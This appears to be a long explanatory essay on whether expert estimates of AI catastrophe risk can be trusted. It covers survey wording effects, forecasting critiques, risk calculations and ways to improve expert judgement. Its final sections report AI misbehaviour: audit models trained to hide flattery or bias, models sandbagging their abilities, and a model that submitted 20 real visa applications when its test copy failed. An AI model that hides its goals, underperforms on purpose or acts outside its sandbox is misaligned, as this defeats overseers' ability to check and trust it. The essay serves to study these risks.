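Suppose an expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% and gives an even chance that the next model will escape from its test environment. The expert says an escape would raise the estimate to 20% and that it would otherwise stay at 5%. The average of those two figures is 12.5%, so the expert's reasoning doesn't support the original 5%. If an expert can't name any event that would change the estimate, it is hard to see what evidence the estimate rests on.

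One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. The institute thinks participants would mostly take such a change as a sign of new information. That is a sensible reason to revise an estimate, but it also means that ten experts who agree may have made far fewer than ten separate judgements.

### How wording changes the answer

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, varying its questions to see how much the wording matters. In 2023, Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each researcher one of three questions about the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

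| Cause in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Yet the researchers who were asked the narrower question gave higher estimates. The gap between the two means would rarely arise by chance, and the medians in the 2022 survey were also 5% for the broader question and 10% for the narrower one. Specifying how a disaster would happen probably makes it easier to imagine, and so makes it seem more likely.

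The median is also unstable here, because people tend to answer in round numbers. Portfolio reports that the median answer to the first question doubled from 5% to 10% between the 2023 survey and the one in December 2024. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, so it would be misleading to say that researchers had become twice as worried.

The researchers' dates for advanced AI vary even more with the wording. In the 2023 survey, the date was 2047 when the question was about machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 when it was about fully automating every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. The December 2024 survey found a similar gap, with dates of 2042 and 2098.

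Grace and colleagues don't know the reason. They note that only the question about tasks told researchers to assume that science would continue without major disruption, while the question about occupations followed others about particular jobs, such as surgeon. The form of the answer also mattered. When researchers named the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do every task, they put it 17 years away, while those who gave the chance for particular years implied 34 years. The expected date affects estimates of catastrophe, since someone who expects such machines in 2116 has less reason to fear a disaster from them by 2100.

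Members of the public gave the most unstable answers. Grace and colleagues cite a Forecasting Research Institute study in which some college graduates estimated the risk from AI as a percentage, while others saw the odds of various rare events and then answered in the form "1 in X". The second group's estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower, a factor of almost a million.

The second version changed the answer format and also supplied examples, so it's unclear which change mattered more. The examples may have pulled answers down, much as asking people about a cheap car first lowers their estimates of what cars cost. Percentages may push answers up, because people rarely think of writing 0.0001%. Neither version is known to be more accurate. Karger says of forecasters in general that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains."

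AI researchers may be less easily swayed because they are trained to work with numbers, but Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect could apply to them. A listener can test an individual expert by asking for the risk as a percentage and, some weeks later, as "1 in X". An expert who says 2% and then 1 in 5,000 has given two estimates that differ by a factor of 100.

Researchers' answers also depend on whether the question mentions extinction. Portfolio describes another study, in which only 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. This is consistent with the AI Impacts surveys, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about existing problems.

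Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises how AI Impacts frames the extinction question. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method. In the paper on the 2023 survey, she and her colleagues say that substantial framing effects are evidence against the forecasts' accuracy. But they found similar answers across several questions, in different years, and among researchers in universities and industry. They take this as robust evidence that most AI researchers see a real risk of extinction or something similar. That seems right about what researchers believe, but it gives a minister little help in deciding whether the risk is 1% or 10%.

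### Whether knowledge or self-selection explains concern

The higher estimates might deserve more trust if the best-informed experts were also the most worried. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those who received an invitation. Field asked how well they knew "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to share some intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Only 21% said they knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it.

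Experts who knew the idea better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. The gap was wider on whether people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly. Of the experts familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed, compared with 41% of the rest. Even so, 77% of all the experts thought that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

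Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. If so, a sceptic who studied the arguments would probably become more worried.

The other explanation is that people who are already worried choose to study AI safety. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI students are very worried about catastrophe. If 30% of the worried students and 1% of the others go into safety research, the field gains 30 worried people and 9 others. About 77% of the new members are then very worried before they have learned anything from working in the field.

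The survey can't show which of the two readings is correct. It included about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme that also funded the work. It tested how well experts knew the vocabulary of safety research, but not how well worried experts knew the best sceptical arguments. The worried experts were slightly less familiar than the others with some practical aspects of machine learning.

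Field also ran an experiment in which each expert read either one of three extracts about the dangers of advanced technology or an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions hardly changed after any of the texts. This is only weak evidence against the idea that knowledge creates concern, because just 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per text, and a few minutes' reading is a poor substitute for years of study.

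AI Impacts found a similar link among its much larger group of researchers. Those who had thought a lot about the question gave extinction or disempowerment a median chance of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. Discussing a related question, Grace and colleagues also note that more thought presumably improves a prediction, but that people may think more about a danger because it already worries them.

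The effect can be large when people choose whether to take part. Researchers asked the audience at a public event at Harvard University a version of AI Impacts' question, and the mean answer was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives self-selection as one likely reason this was so far above the AI researchers' 16.2%, along with changes in the wording and more than two years of AI progress.

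Self-selection can also make a group of experts less worried. People who are excited about AI are more likely to build a career in it, and people who think it could kill everyone may refuse to work for a company that develops it. Sarma and colleagues note that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. So a developer's staff could agree that the risk is low for much the same reason that safety researchers agree it is high.

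Asking people for their estimates before they enter the field, and again several years later, would help to separate the effect of what they learn there from the effect of who chooses to enter. Without such records, a listener can at least ask what an expert believed at the start and which evidence changed the estimate most. People often misremember their earlier views, so an old article or email is more reliable than the expert's memory.

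## Whether anyone can be calibrated about a catastrophe that has never happened

Experts who agree and give consistent answers could still all be wrong about AI catastrophe, and they have no record of past catastrophes to check themselves against. As long as nothing happens, a forecaster who said 1% and one who said 10% will look almost equally good.

People in the industry still exchange estimates of p(doom), the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and that some people mean literal extinction by "doom" while others include the collapse of civilisation. Some researchers conclude that governments should ignore such numbers, while others conclude that governments can't avoid relying on some number, even if they never state it.

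### The case against using the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only from past cases, a theory, or personal judgement. They think all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they count as similar, which is good enough for selling insurance. Similar cases are harder to find for political events. Tetlock gives the example of whether Greece would leave the eurozone in 2015, when no country had ever left it. A forecaster could have compared this with failed negotiations, with countries leaving international agreements, or with forced changes of currency. People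 have compared extinction by AI with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

They accept that this is a matter of degree, because no event has a single correct reference class. With AI, though, the choice of class can determine almost the whole answer. That seemed to happen when worried experts and sceptics worked together for eight weeks and their risk estimates still differed by a factor of more than 160.

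A good theory can make past cases unnecessary. A poker player, for example, can calculate the odds of a hand from the cards in the pack. Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody has a comparable model of AI risk. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it must do about as many calculations as a brain. Even if they are right, their estimates don't show whether people would lose control of such an AI.

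That leaves personal judgement, which might deserve trust if the forecaster had a good record on similar questions. But an excellent record of predicting elections would persuade few people to believe a forecaster who announced that aliens would land within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the reasons that participants in the 2022 tournament gave for their estimates, and found mostly speculation. Participants suggested, for example, that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally wipe out humanity, or that it might look for resources in space and leave people alone.

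To avoid the long wait for results, researchers have tried rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. This method, called reciprocal scoring, worked as well as ordinary scoring for forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it would work for AI, where forecasters have little evidence to examine and can look up the previous tournament's results. A forecaster who believed the risk was 0.01%, but knew that superforecasters had last settled on 0.38%, would expect a better reward for giving a figure close to 0.38%.

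Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that forecasts of extinction are too high. One reason is that worried people are more likely to take up the subject. Another is the logarithmic score, which some forecasting sites use instead of the Brier score. It is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so a forecaster who gives an event zero probability gets an infinite penalty if it happens. Narayanan and Kapoor think this encourages unsure forecasters to report the higher end of a range.

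This second reason is weaker than it looks. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million. Under both the Brier and the logarithmic score, the forecaster does best on average by reporting the mean of the two, which is about 0.5%. That is half the higher figure and about 5,000 times the lower one, but it is also the right figure for deciding how much to spend on precautions, because the forecaster gives the higher risk a 50% chance of being correct.

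Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk. They find those reasons less persuasive and leave them aside, because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom must prove their case. That political principle may be a good reason for a government to hold back, but it has no bearing on whether the forecasts are too high or too low.

They want governments to adopt policies that would be useful across a wide range of risk levels, including a negligible one, and they oppose restrictions on AI development.

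### What they have changed since 2024

Narayanan and Kapoor repeated the argument with little change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a long essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), they wrote that a government needs a stronger justification for restricting an activity before any harm has occurred. *At a glance*, a guide to their work, still listed the 2024 essay among their foundational pieces in September 2026.

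After the containment failures of 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admitted in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, had underestimated how fast AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity, and had paid too little attention to accidents during development and testing. They now see an urgent need for better ways to control AI agents. In Persuasion's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan included threats to humanity's existence among the "valid things to worry about" and welcomed research on them.

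These revisions are candid, but without a number readers can't tell how much the authors changed their view of the most serious risk. A forecaster who reported moving from 0.1% to 0.3% would have told them more, even if neither figure was accurate.

### Why people keep using numbers

Defenders of forecasting, some of whom work for forecasting websites, reply that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, but in words such as "negligible", which can hide disagreement.

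Lina Khan, then chair of America's Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that this was about a thousand times too high for the label, which would put their limit near 0.015%. Without the number, they and Khan might have thought they agreed, though Narayanan and Kapoor use the example to show how differently people understand the same number.

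Numbers also make it easier to follow a changing situation. In the winter of 2021–22, officials and commentators described a Russian invasion of Ukraine as anything from unlikely to a "distinct possibility". The combined estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. One success doesn't prove that the forecasters were calibrated, and they could see troops gathering at a border. The example is better evidence that numbers make changes in risk easier to follow than that anyone can accurately estimate the probability of extinction.

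Contradictions are also easier to find when experts give numbers. An expert who says only that catastrophe is "unlikely" and that a model's escape would make them "more worried" will probably never discover whether the two statements are consistent.

The defenders mostly accept that none of this makes an estimate accurate. They think ministers will learn more from the events that forecasters identify as warning signs than from the exact p(doom). Narayanan and Kapoor also see value in forecasting AI's milestones and its effects on the economy, so the two sides are closer here than the titles of their papers suggest.

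### Uncertainty in both directions

A reader of the 2024 essay raised a more serious objection. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can know that restricting AI development would increase it, yet Narayanan and Kapoor say restrictions are likely to do so. The reader accepted that policies should help even if the risk is negligible, and asked whether they shouldn't also help if it is high.

The objection rules out any confident claim that restrictions are harmful, but it doesn't show that they are beneficial, because the harm they might do is also uncertain. If a government delays a useful medical AI, people may die whom the system would have saved. Ignorance about the danger therefore favours neither caution nor speed until someone compares the harm each might do.

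Another reader asked what p(doom) assumes people will do about the danger. With an asteroid, astronomers can estimate the chance of a collision if nobody intervenes, then estimate how much a deflection mission would help. AI has no such baseline, because people create the danger and the protection together. For example, a company may make a model more controllable simply to sell a better product.

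A minister who hears that the risk is 2%, and drops safety rules that the expert was counting on, makes the estimate obsolete.

### The probability behind every decision

A minister who distrusts every estimate of AI risk must still decide whether to allow, delay or forbid the next frontier model. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on how the public should judge warnings of disaster, argues that rough and disputed probabilities are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is one of the choices. The engineers who warned against launching *Challenger* also had no large statistical trials to rely on.

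Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, argue that every choice implies some view of the odds. Suppose a six-month delay would cost $10 billion, and the disaster it might prevent would cost $100 trillion. Considering only money, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 1 in 10,000 ($10 billion ÷ $100 trillion). A government that rejects the delay as too expensive is acting as if the reduction were smaller than that.

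The minister only needs to judge whether the delay would lower the chance of disaster by more than 1 in 10,000, not by exactly how much. Suppose the delay would remove a tenth of whatever risk there is. An expert who puts the total risk at 10% and one who puts it at 1% should both support the delay, since it would lower the chance of disaster by 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. An expert who puts the risk at 0.01% should oppose it, since the reduction would be only 1 in 100,000. The gap between 10% and 1% is larger in percentage points than the gap between 1% and 0.01%, but only the second gap affects the decision.

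The calculation shows what the minister's decision implies about the probability of catastrophe, but not whether the minister knows that probability. A minister may also have refused the delay for reasons other than cost. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a democratic government must be able to explain its restrictions to citizens who reasonably reject the beliefs behind them. Someone could think the delay worthwhile and still oppose it because the government couldn't justify it to those citizens.

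They also warn against treating extinction as infinitely bad, because any probability above zero would then outweigh everything else, as in Pascal's argument that even a slim chance of God's existence makes belief worthwhile. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are "very far from tiny". Many of them are, but that can't persuade anyone who rejects those claims. Putting a finite figure on the loss, as in the example of the delay, avoids the infinity, but the minister still faces a dispute about the odds.

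### Whether scores could expose an overestimate

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue mathematically that even a long record of forecasts couldn't show that someone habitually exaggerates rare dangers.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. F always reports it. G does too, unless it is below 1%, in which case G reports 1%, even for an event whose true chance is one in a million. F and G forecast different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that we would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, and a trillion with the Brier score, for a 95% chance that F gets the better score.

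The figures agree with the reasoning in their footnote. G's minimum, ε, is 0.01 here. G's forecasts differ from F's for only a fraction ε of the events, and even there the expected difference in scores is small. Averaged over all events, F's advantage is proportional to ε² with the logarithmic score and ε³ with the Brier score. The effect of luck on an average score is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of forecasts. The N needed to distinguish F's advantage from luck is therefore proportional to 1/ε⁴ with the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ with the Brier score. For ε = 0.01, these are 100 million and a trillion.

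The footnote gives only orders of magnitude. F's average advantage is about ε²/4 with the logarithmic score and ε³/3 with the Brier score. With these constants and the exact variances, each forecaster needs about 2 billion or 2 trillion forecasts, so Narayanan and Kapoor slightly understate the problem on their own assumptions.

But that result rests mostly on the assumption that F and G forecast different events. When they do, the comparison depends mainly on luck with events that have nothing to do with rare dangers. F might happen to get many questions with probabilities close to 50%, which are hard to score well on, while G gets easier ones. If F and G forecast the same events, they receive identical scores on the 99% of events where they agree, and that luck cancels out.

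| What F and G forecast | Forecasts needed, logarithmic score | Forecasts needed, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different events | 2 billion each | 2 trillion each |
| The same events, with chances from 0 to 100% | 140,000 | 100,000 |
| The same events, all with chances below 1% | 1,400 | 1,000 |

(The usual shortcut, which assumes that the total scores follow a bell curve, gives about 108,000 and 1,080 for the logarithmic score. Those figures are a little too low, because very few of the rare events happen and the totals are lopsided.)

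A gross exaggeration would show up even sooner. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events, and none of them happens. If 1% were right, the chance of that result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the true chance of each event were one in a million, the same result would be almost certain, which makes it about 20 times more likely than if 1% were right. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call systematic overestimation of such risks "empirically undetectable".

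A scoring rule can measure a forecaster's skill only if there are 300 comparable cases, and "AI catastrophe by 2100" is a single case. Dividing it into 75 years wouldn't produce 75 independent cases, because the same companies and safeguards carry over and the models grow more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody's skill at this forecast has been measured. Their point about the missing reference class is enough to support that conclusion, and the scoring example adds little.

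Smaller events could still provide useful evidence. Organisers could ask many forecasters the same thousand questions about unlikely AI incidents, such as whether a particular company will report an agent's escape in the next three months. After a few years, we could check how well calibrated each forecaster was. A forecaster who did well might still be wrong about catastrophe, because skill at predicting one kind of event may not carry over to another. But if the events a forecaster gave a 1% chance happened 10% of the time, or far less than 1% of the time, we would have good reason to distrust their smaller probabilities.

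### Where theory has replaced experience

Scientists sometimes estimate the chance of a disaster that nobody has seen. Narayanan and Kapoor accept one such estimate, for an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity. Astronomers use observations of thousands of small impacts to work out how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, then extend that relationship to impacts larger than any on record. Data from nuclear tests help show how large an explosion must be to raise enough dust to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide.

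The estimate of asteroid risk relies on both a great deal of experience and physics that is the same for small and large rocks. We could similarly count minor AI accidents and extrapolate to severe ones, but this would work only if they had the same kinds of causes, as small and large impacts do. A coding agent that deletes the wrong file may have very little in common with an agent that deliberately hides from its developer.

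In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. That figure reflected their uncertainty about whether it was already on course to hit, which further measurements resolved. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if we don't know whether it is really zero but could find out through more research. They count both YR4 and catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its makers never intended, as speculative. They don't count nuclear war, because more observation is unlikely to remove the uncertainty.

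The distinction helps in deciding what to do first, since research is worth more when it can settle the question, but it doesn't make the present risk any smaller. If there is an 80% chance that the danger is zero and a 20% chance that it is 10%, the right figure until someone finds out is 2%. Astronomers measured the asteroid YR4 more urgently because they were uncertain about the danger. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, disputes setting speculative risks apart at all.

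Engineers had much less experience to draw on when they first estimated the risk of a nuclear reactor melting down. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study, a project for America's nuclear regulator, traced how failures of pumps, valves and operators could combine to melt a reactor's core. It used the failure rates of the parts to estimate the chance at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. An official review concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted.

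The world's power reactors have run for a total of roughly 20,000 years, so at the study's rate we would expect about one meltdown. The three worst accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, melted the cores of five reactors. If we count each accident as one independent event, the chance of three or more at that rate is about 8%. The comparison is also a little unfair to the study, which examined two American designs that were both very different from the Chernobyl reactor.

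The estimate was probably too low, but by a factor of a few, far less than the thousandfold error NASA's managers made about the Shuttle. Such calculations can go wrong by assuming that backup systems fail independently, which makes it seem extremely unlikely that several will fail together. At Fukushima, a single tsunami disabled the power supplies of several reactors at once. A single cause could also disable several AI safeguards at once.

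### The two bomb calculations

The physicists who built the first nuclear weapons had to judge an event they could not safely test by trial and error. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would make nitrogen in the air fuse, and that the reaction would spread through the atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe soon calculated that it wouldn't.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller gave the full reasoning in a Los Alamos report in 1946, a year after the first test. They compared the energy burning nitrogen could release with the energy such hot air would lose as radiation. Even with assumptions that favoured ignition, the air lost energy faster than it gained it, so the reaction would die out. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. Hundreds of later tests in the open air have supported their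 conclusion.

The same laboratory got a different calculation badly wrong. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, codenamed Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. The designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15. They had expected lithium-7, which made up most of the bomb's lithium, to contribute almost nothing, but the bomb's neutrons broke it apart and produced tritium, which fed the explosion. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew later died.

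One success and one failure don't show that physicists' calculations fail half the time, because the two tasks differed in difficulty. To rule out the air burning, the physicists only had to show that energy losses exceeded gains, and they could leave a margin for error. Castle Bravo's designers had to include every important reaction to predict the size of the explosion. But an overlooked reaction could in principle have invalidated the first calculation too, and Castle Bravo's designers had no feeling that anything was missing.

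Theories of AI catastrophe don't yet offer even a comparison of that kind between two measurable quantities. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, 2026) derives rough values of p(doom) from a classification of the arguments about whether AI will destroy humanity. Such a classification can help someone notice that they have forgotten a way for people to survive, or counted one twice. But for now, the probability of each branch still comes from the same kind of judgement that the theory was supposed to replace.

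### Allowing for a flawed argument

Castle Bravo suggests that a small calculated risk should come with a second question, about how likely the calculation is to be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to include the answer. They point out that a risk assessment gives the probability of a disaster only on the condition that its main argument is correct. The full probability is

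P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the disaster, and A means the safety report's argument is sound. P(X|A) is the figure in the report, and P(X|not A) is the chance of disaster if the argument is unsound.

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, the risk is 1%. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes 0.99 × 0.000001, or about one in a million, to the overall risk. The possibility that it is flawed contributes 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. The total is therefore about 1 in 10,000, roughly a hundred times the report's figure.

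Further work on the same argument hardly helps. Even if the refined calculation gave one in a billion, the total risk would still be about 1 in 10,000. A separate argument would help far more. If it also had a 1% chance of being flawed, independently of the first, the chance that both were flawed would be 1 in 10,000. With a 1% risk of disaster in that case, the total risk would be about two in a million. But two teams that trained together and used the same data might well share a flaw, so the real improvement could be much smaller.

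*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might produce a dangerous black hole. It argues that the upper limit on the risk depends mostly on the chance that the safety assessment is flawed. To indicate how often experts make mistakes, it cites research that found flawed statistical results in about one in ten articles in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. That rate shouldn't be used directly as the chance that the collider's assessment is flawed, because many statistical errors leave an article's conclusion intact, and physicists checked the collider's safety far more thoroughly than reviewers check a typical article.

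Under the formula, everyday actions such as dropping a pencil still count as safe. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, and any argument that it won't might contain a mistake. But people have dropped pencils countless times, so the risk would be negligible even if the argument were wrong (P(X|not A) is almost zero). Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg add that their reasoning matters even to someone who thinks it is probably mistaken. If there is a 90% chance that we should accept the report's estimate of one in a million, and a 10% chance that the right figure is 1 in 10,000, the average is about 1 in 92,000, or eleven times the report's estimate.

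For a new technology, P(X|not A) is the hardest number to choose, because it applies when our understanding has failed. Changing it from 1% to 10% in the example raises the total risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. A minister therefore can't get a precise answer from the formula, but can use it to reject an estimate of "one in a million" from a team whose arguments have failed much more often than that.

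Worried experts also have to allow for mistakes in their arguments, which can lower their estimates. Suppose an argument implies a 20% risk of AI catastrophe but has a 30% chance of being wrong, in which case the risk is 1%. The total risk is then 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 0.3, or about 14%. The formula raises tiny estimates dramatically because an estimate of one in a million has far more room to rise than to fall. Estimates of several per cent can move in either direction, usually by much less.

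Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg recommend looking for testable predictions, which can expose a flawed argument before it matters. People who argue that AI systems will hide their goals from their makers, and people who argue that monitoring will catch any that do, could say in advance what results they expect from the next round of tests.

### What survivors cannot observe

Humanity's survival so far may not be even weak evidence that extinction is unlikely, because nobody would have been left to record an extinction. If 1,024 inhabited planets each faced a 50% chance of extinction every century, we would expect one to survive ten centuries. Its inhabitants would find no extinction in their history, just as the inhabitants of a perfectly safe planet would.

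Suppose they first thought their planet was equally likely to be safe or dangerous in this way. Survival was certain if it was safe and had a 1 in 1,024 chance if it was dangerous, so by Bayes' rule they should now be 99.9% sure that it is safe. Some philosophers object that the survivors should still say 50%, because they were bound to observe their own survival on either kind of planet.

In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argue that the Earth's record makes the largest natural disasters look rarer than they are, because planets that suffered one recently have nobody to observe the evidence. The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the lack of observers on those planets does not bias our estimates.

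A story by another philosopher, John Leslie, illustrates the objection. A prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, who all miss. The prisoner could never have observed being dead, but it would be absurd not to wonder whether they missed on purpose. The prisoner knew before the shots that death was likely if the marksmen meant to hit, so surviving is evidence that they did not.

Today's adults can treat their survival so far as ordinary evidence about AI risk, because they were alive before frontier AI existed and could have made predictions about the years that followed. They don't first have to settle how to reason about disasters that might have prevented humans from evolving. But the evidence is still very weak. If the chance of catastrophe by 2100 were 10%, spread evenly over the years from 2026, the chance of getting through the first five years would be about 99.3%. If it were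 1%, the chance would be about 99.9%, so five years without a catastrophe would hardly help anyone choose between the two estimates.

Smaller disasters leave witnesses, so their record doesn't have this gap. Investigators could study an AI-caused accident that killed a thousand people, or an agent that kept itself running for a month against its developer's wishes. An expert who thinks catastrophe is likely can predict how many such events will happen before it, and how soon.

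## Using and improving a judgement that fails the checks

Organisations can give experts some of the feedback they lack and ask for their judgement in ways that reduce error. A minister still has to decide how much weight that judgement deserves.

### Near-term questions that bear on the long-run estimate

Cruxes, the near-term questions that sceptics and worried experts searched for together, can give experts some feedback long before 2100. Good cruxes are hard to find. Forecasting websites have hundreds of questions about AI, but many of the answers would hardly change anyone's view of the danger.

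In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way of finding better questions. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change that estimate. For each event, they said what their new estimate would be if it happened. The answers form a tree because one event can lead to another, say from 2030 to 2050 to 2070. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precisely worded questions. One is whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will have caused disruption such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year, or keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election.

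A good question has a possible answer that would change the estimate and is reasonably likely to come up. For example, a forecaster who puts the risk at 1% might raise it to 5% after an event with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, but only to 2% after an event with a 30% chance. Learning whether the first event happened would move the estimate up or down by an average of 0.008 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for the second, so it is better to ask about the second.

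Eight superforecasters rated 13 of the new questions and ten of the most popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the popular ones. Among questions due by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 40 if the two sets were equally informative.

Even with its ninefold advantage, the question about frozen assets and elections would remove, on average, only 3.55% of a superforecaster's uncertainty about extinction. The best question, whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response, would remove 6.34%, but an organisation can hardly plan to learn from such a disaster. The ratings are also rough, since McCaslin and colleagues had only eight forecasters, who gave some answers in under a minute. Forecasters may also change their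 minds less in 2030 than they now predict.

Even with a perfect set of questions, experts would learn only whether they were right about 2030, not whether the events they chose lead towards extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much a side that proves right about 2030 should be trusted about 2100.

Near-term questions are most useful when someone has decided in advance what to do about the answers. Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers for rethinking a plan, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects by themselves. They also want forecasts of the risk under different policies, because a minister who is told only that the risk is 20% can't tell whether a particular measure would lower it. An expert could estimate the chance of an escape next year with outside inspections of test environments and without them. However, only one of those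 forecasts can be checked against what happens, because the government will either require the inspections or not.

### Practice cases with known answers

A trainee radiologist can practise on old scans for which later tests confirmed the diagnosis. AI researchers can create similar cases by giving a model a hidden fault and asking others to find it. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, for example, teams looked for an objective that researchers had planted in a model.

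Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made 56 practice models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and is trained not to admit it. Another AI model, the investigator, questioned each practice model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation and 58.0% with the best extra tool.

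The average combines very different results. With that tool, the investigator succeeded in about 87% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour in one way, but it added little on models that had learned it in another. An auditor who practised only on the easier models would become much too confident. Some tools also produced good evidence that the investigator ignored or misread.

People have found such cases hard too. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which human auditors had to say which of five models were hiding their abilities. They classified one model correctly at first and two on a second attempt, while tossing a coin would get 2.5 right on average. Five models are too few to measure anyone's skill, but the auditors learned within weeks that their methods were less reliable than they needed to be.

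Practice cases give fast and accurate feedback, but nobody knows how representative they are. A fault that arises by accident, or one that a capable model tries to conceal, may look very different from one that researchers planted. Both studies tested auditors, but neither was designed to show that people improve with practice. Before claiming that its reviewers have learned from such cases, a developer should test them on new ones, made by a different team in a different way.

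### Shared reports of near misses

A single company sees few serious incidents, so its staff would learn faster if they also heard about other companies' incidents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes one that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and used that instead. It submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. Other developers that test models on copies of websites can now check what their models do when a copy fails.

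OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour in September, along with a new procedure for disclosing such cases. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, the company will publish some reports before fully fixing the problem, and expects them to help developers whose systems are only now reaching similar capabilities. This would warn those developers of behaviour their own models haven't yet shown. An analyst quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* welcomed the procedure but noted that it is internal and voluntary.

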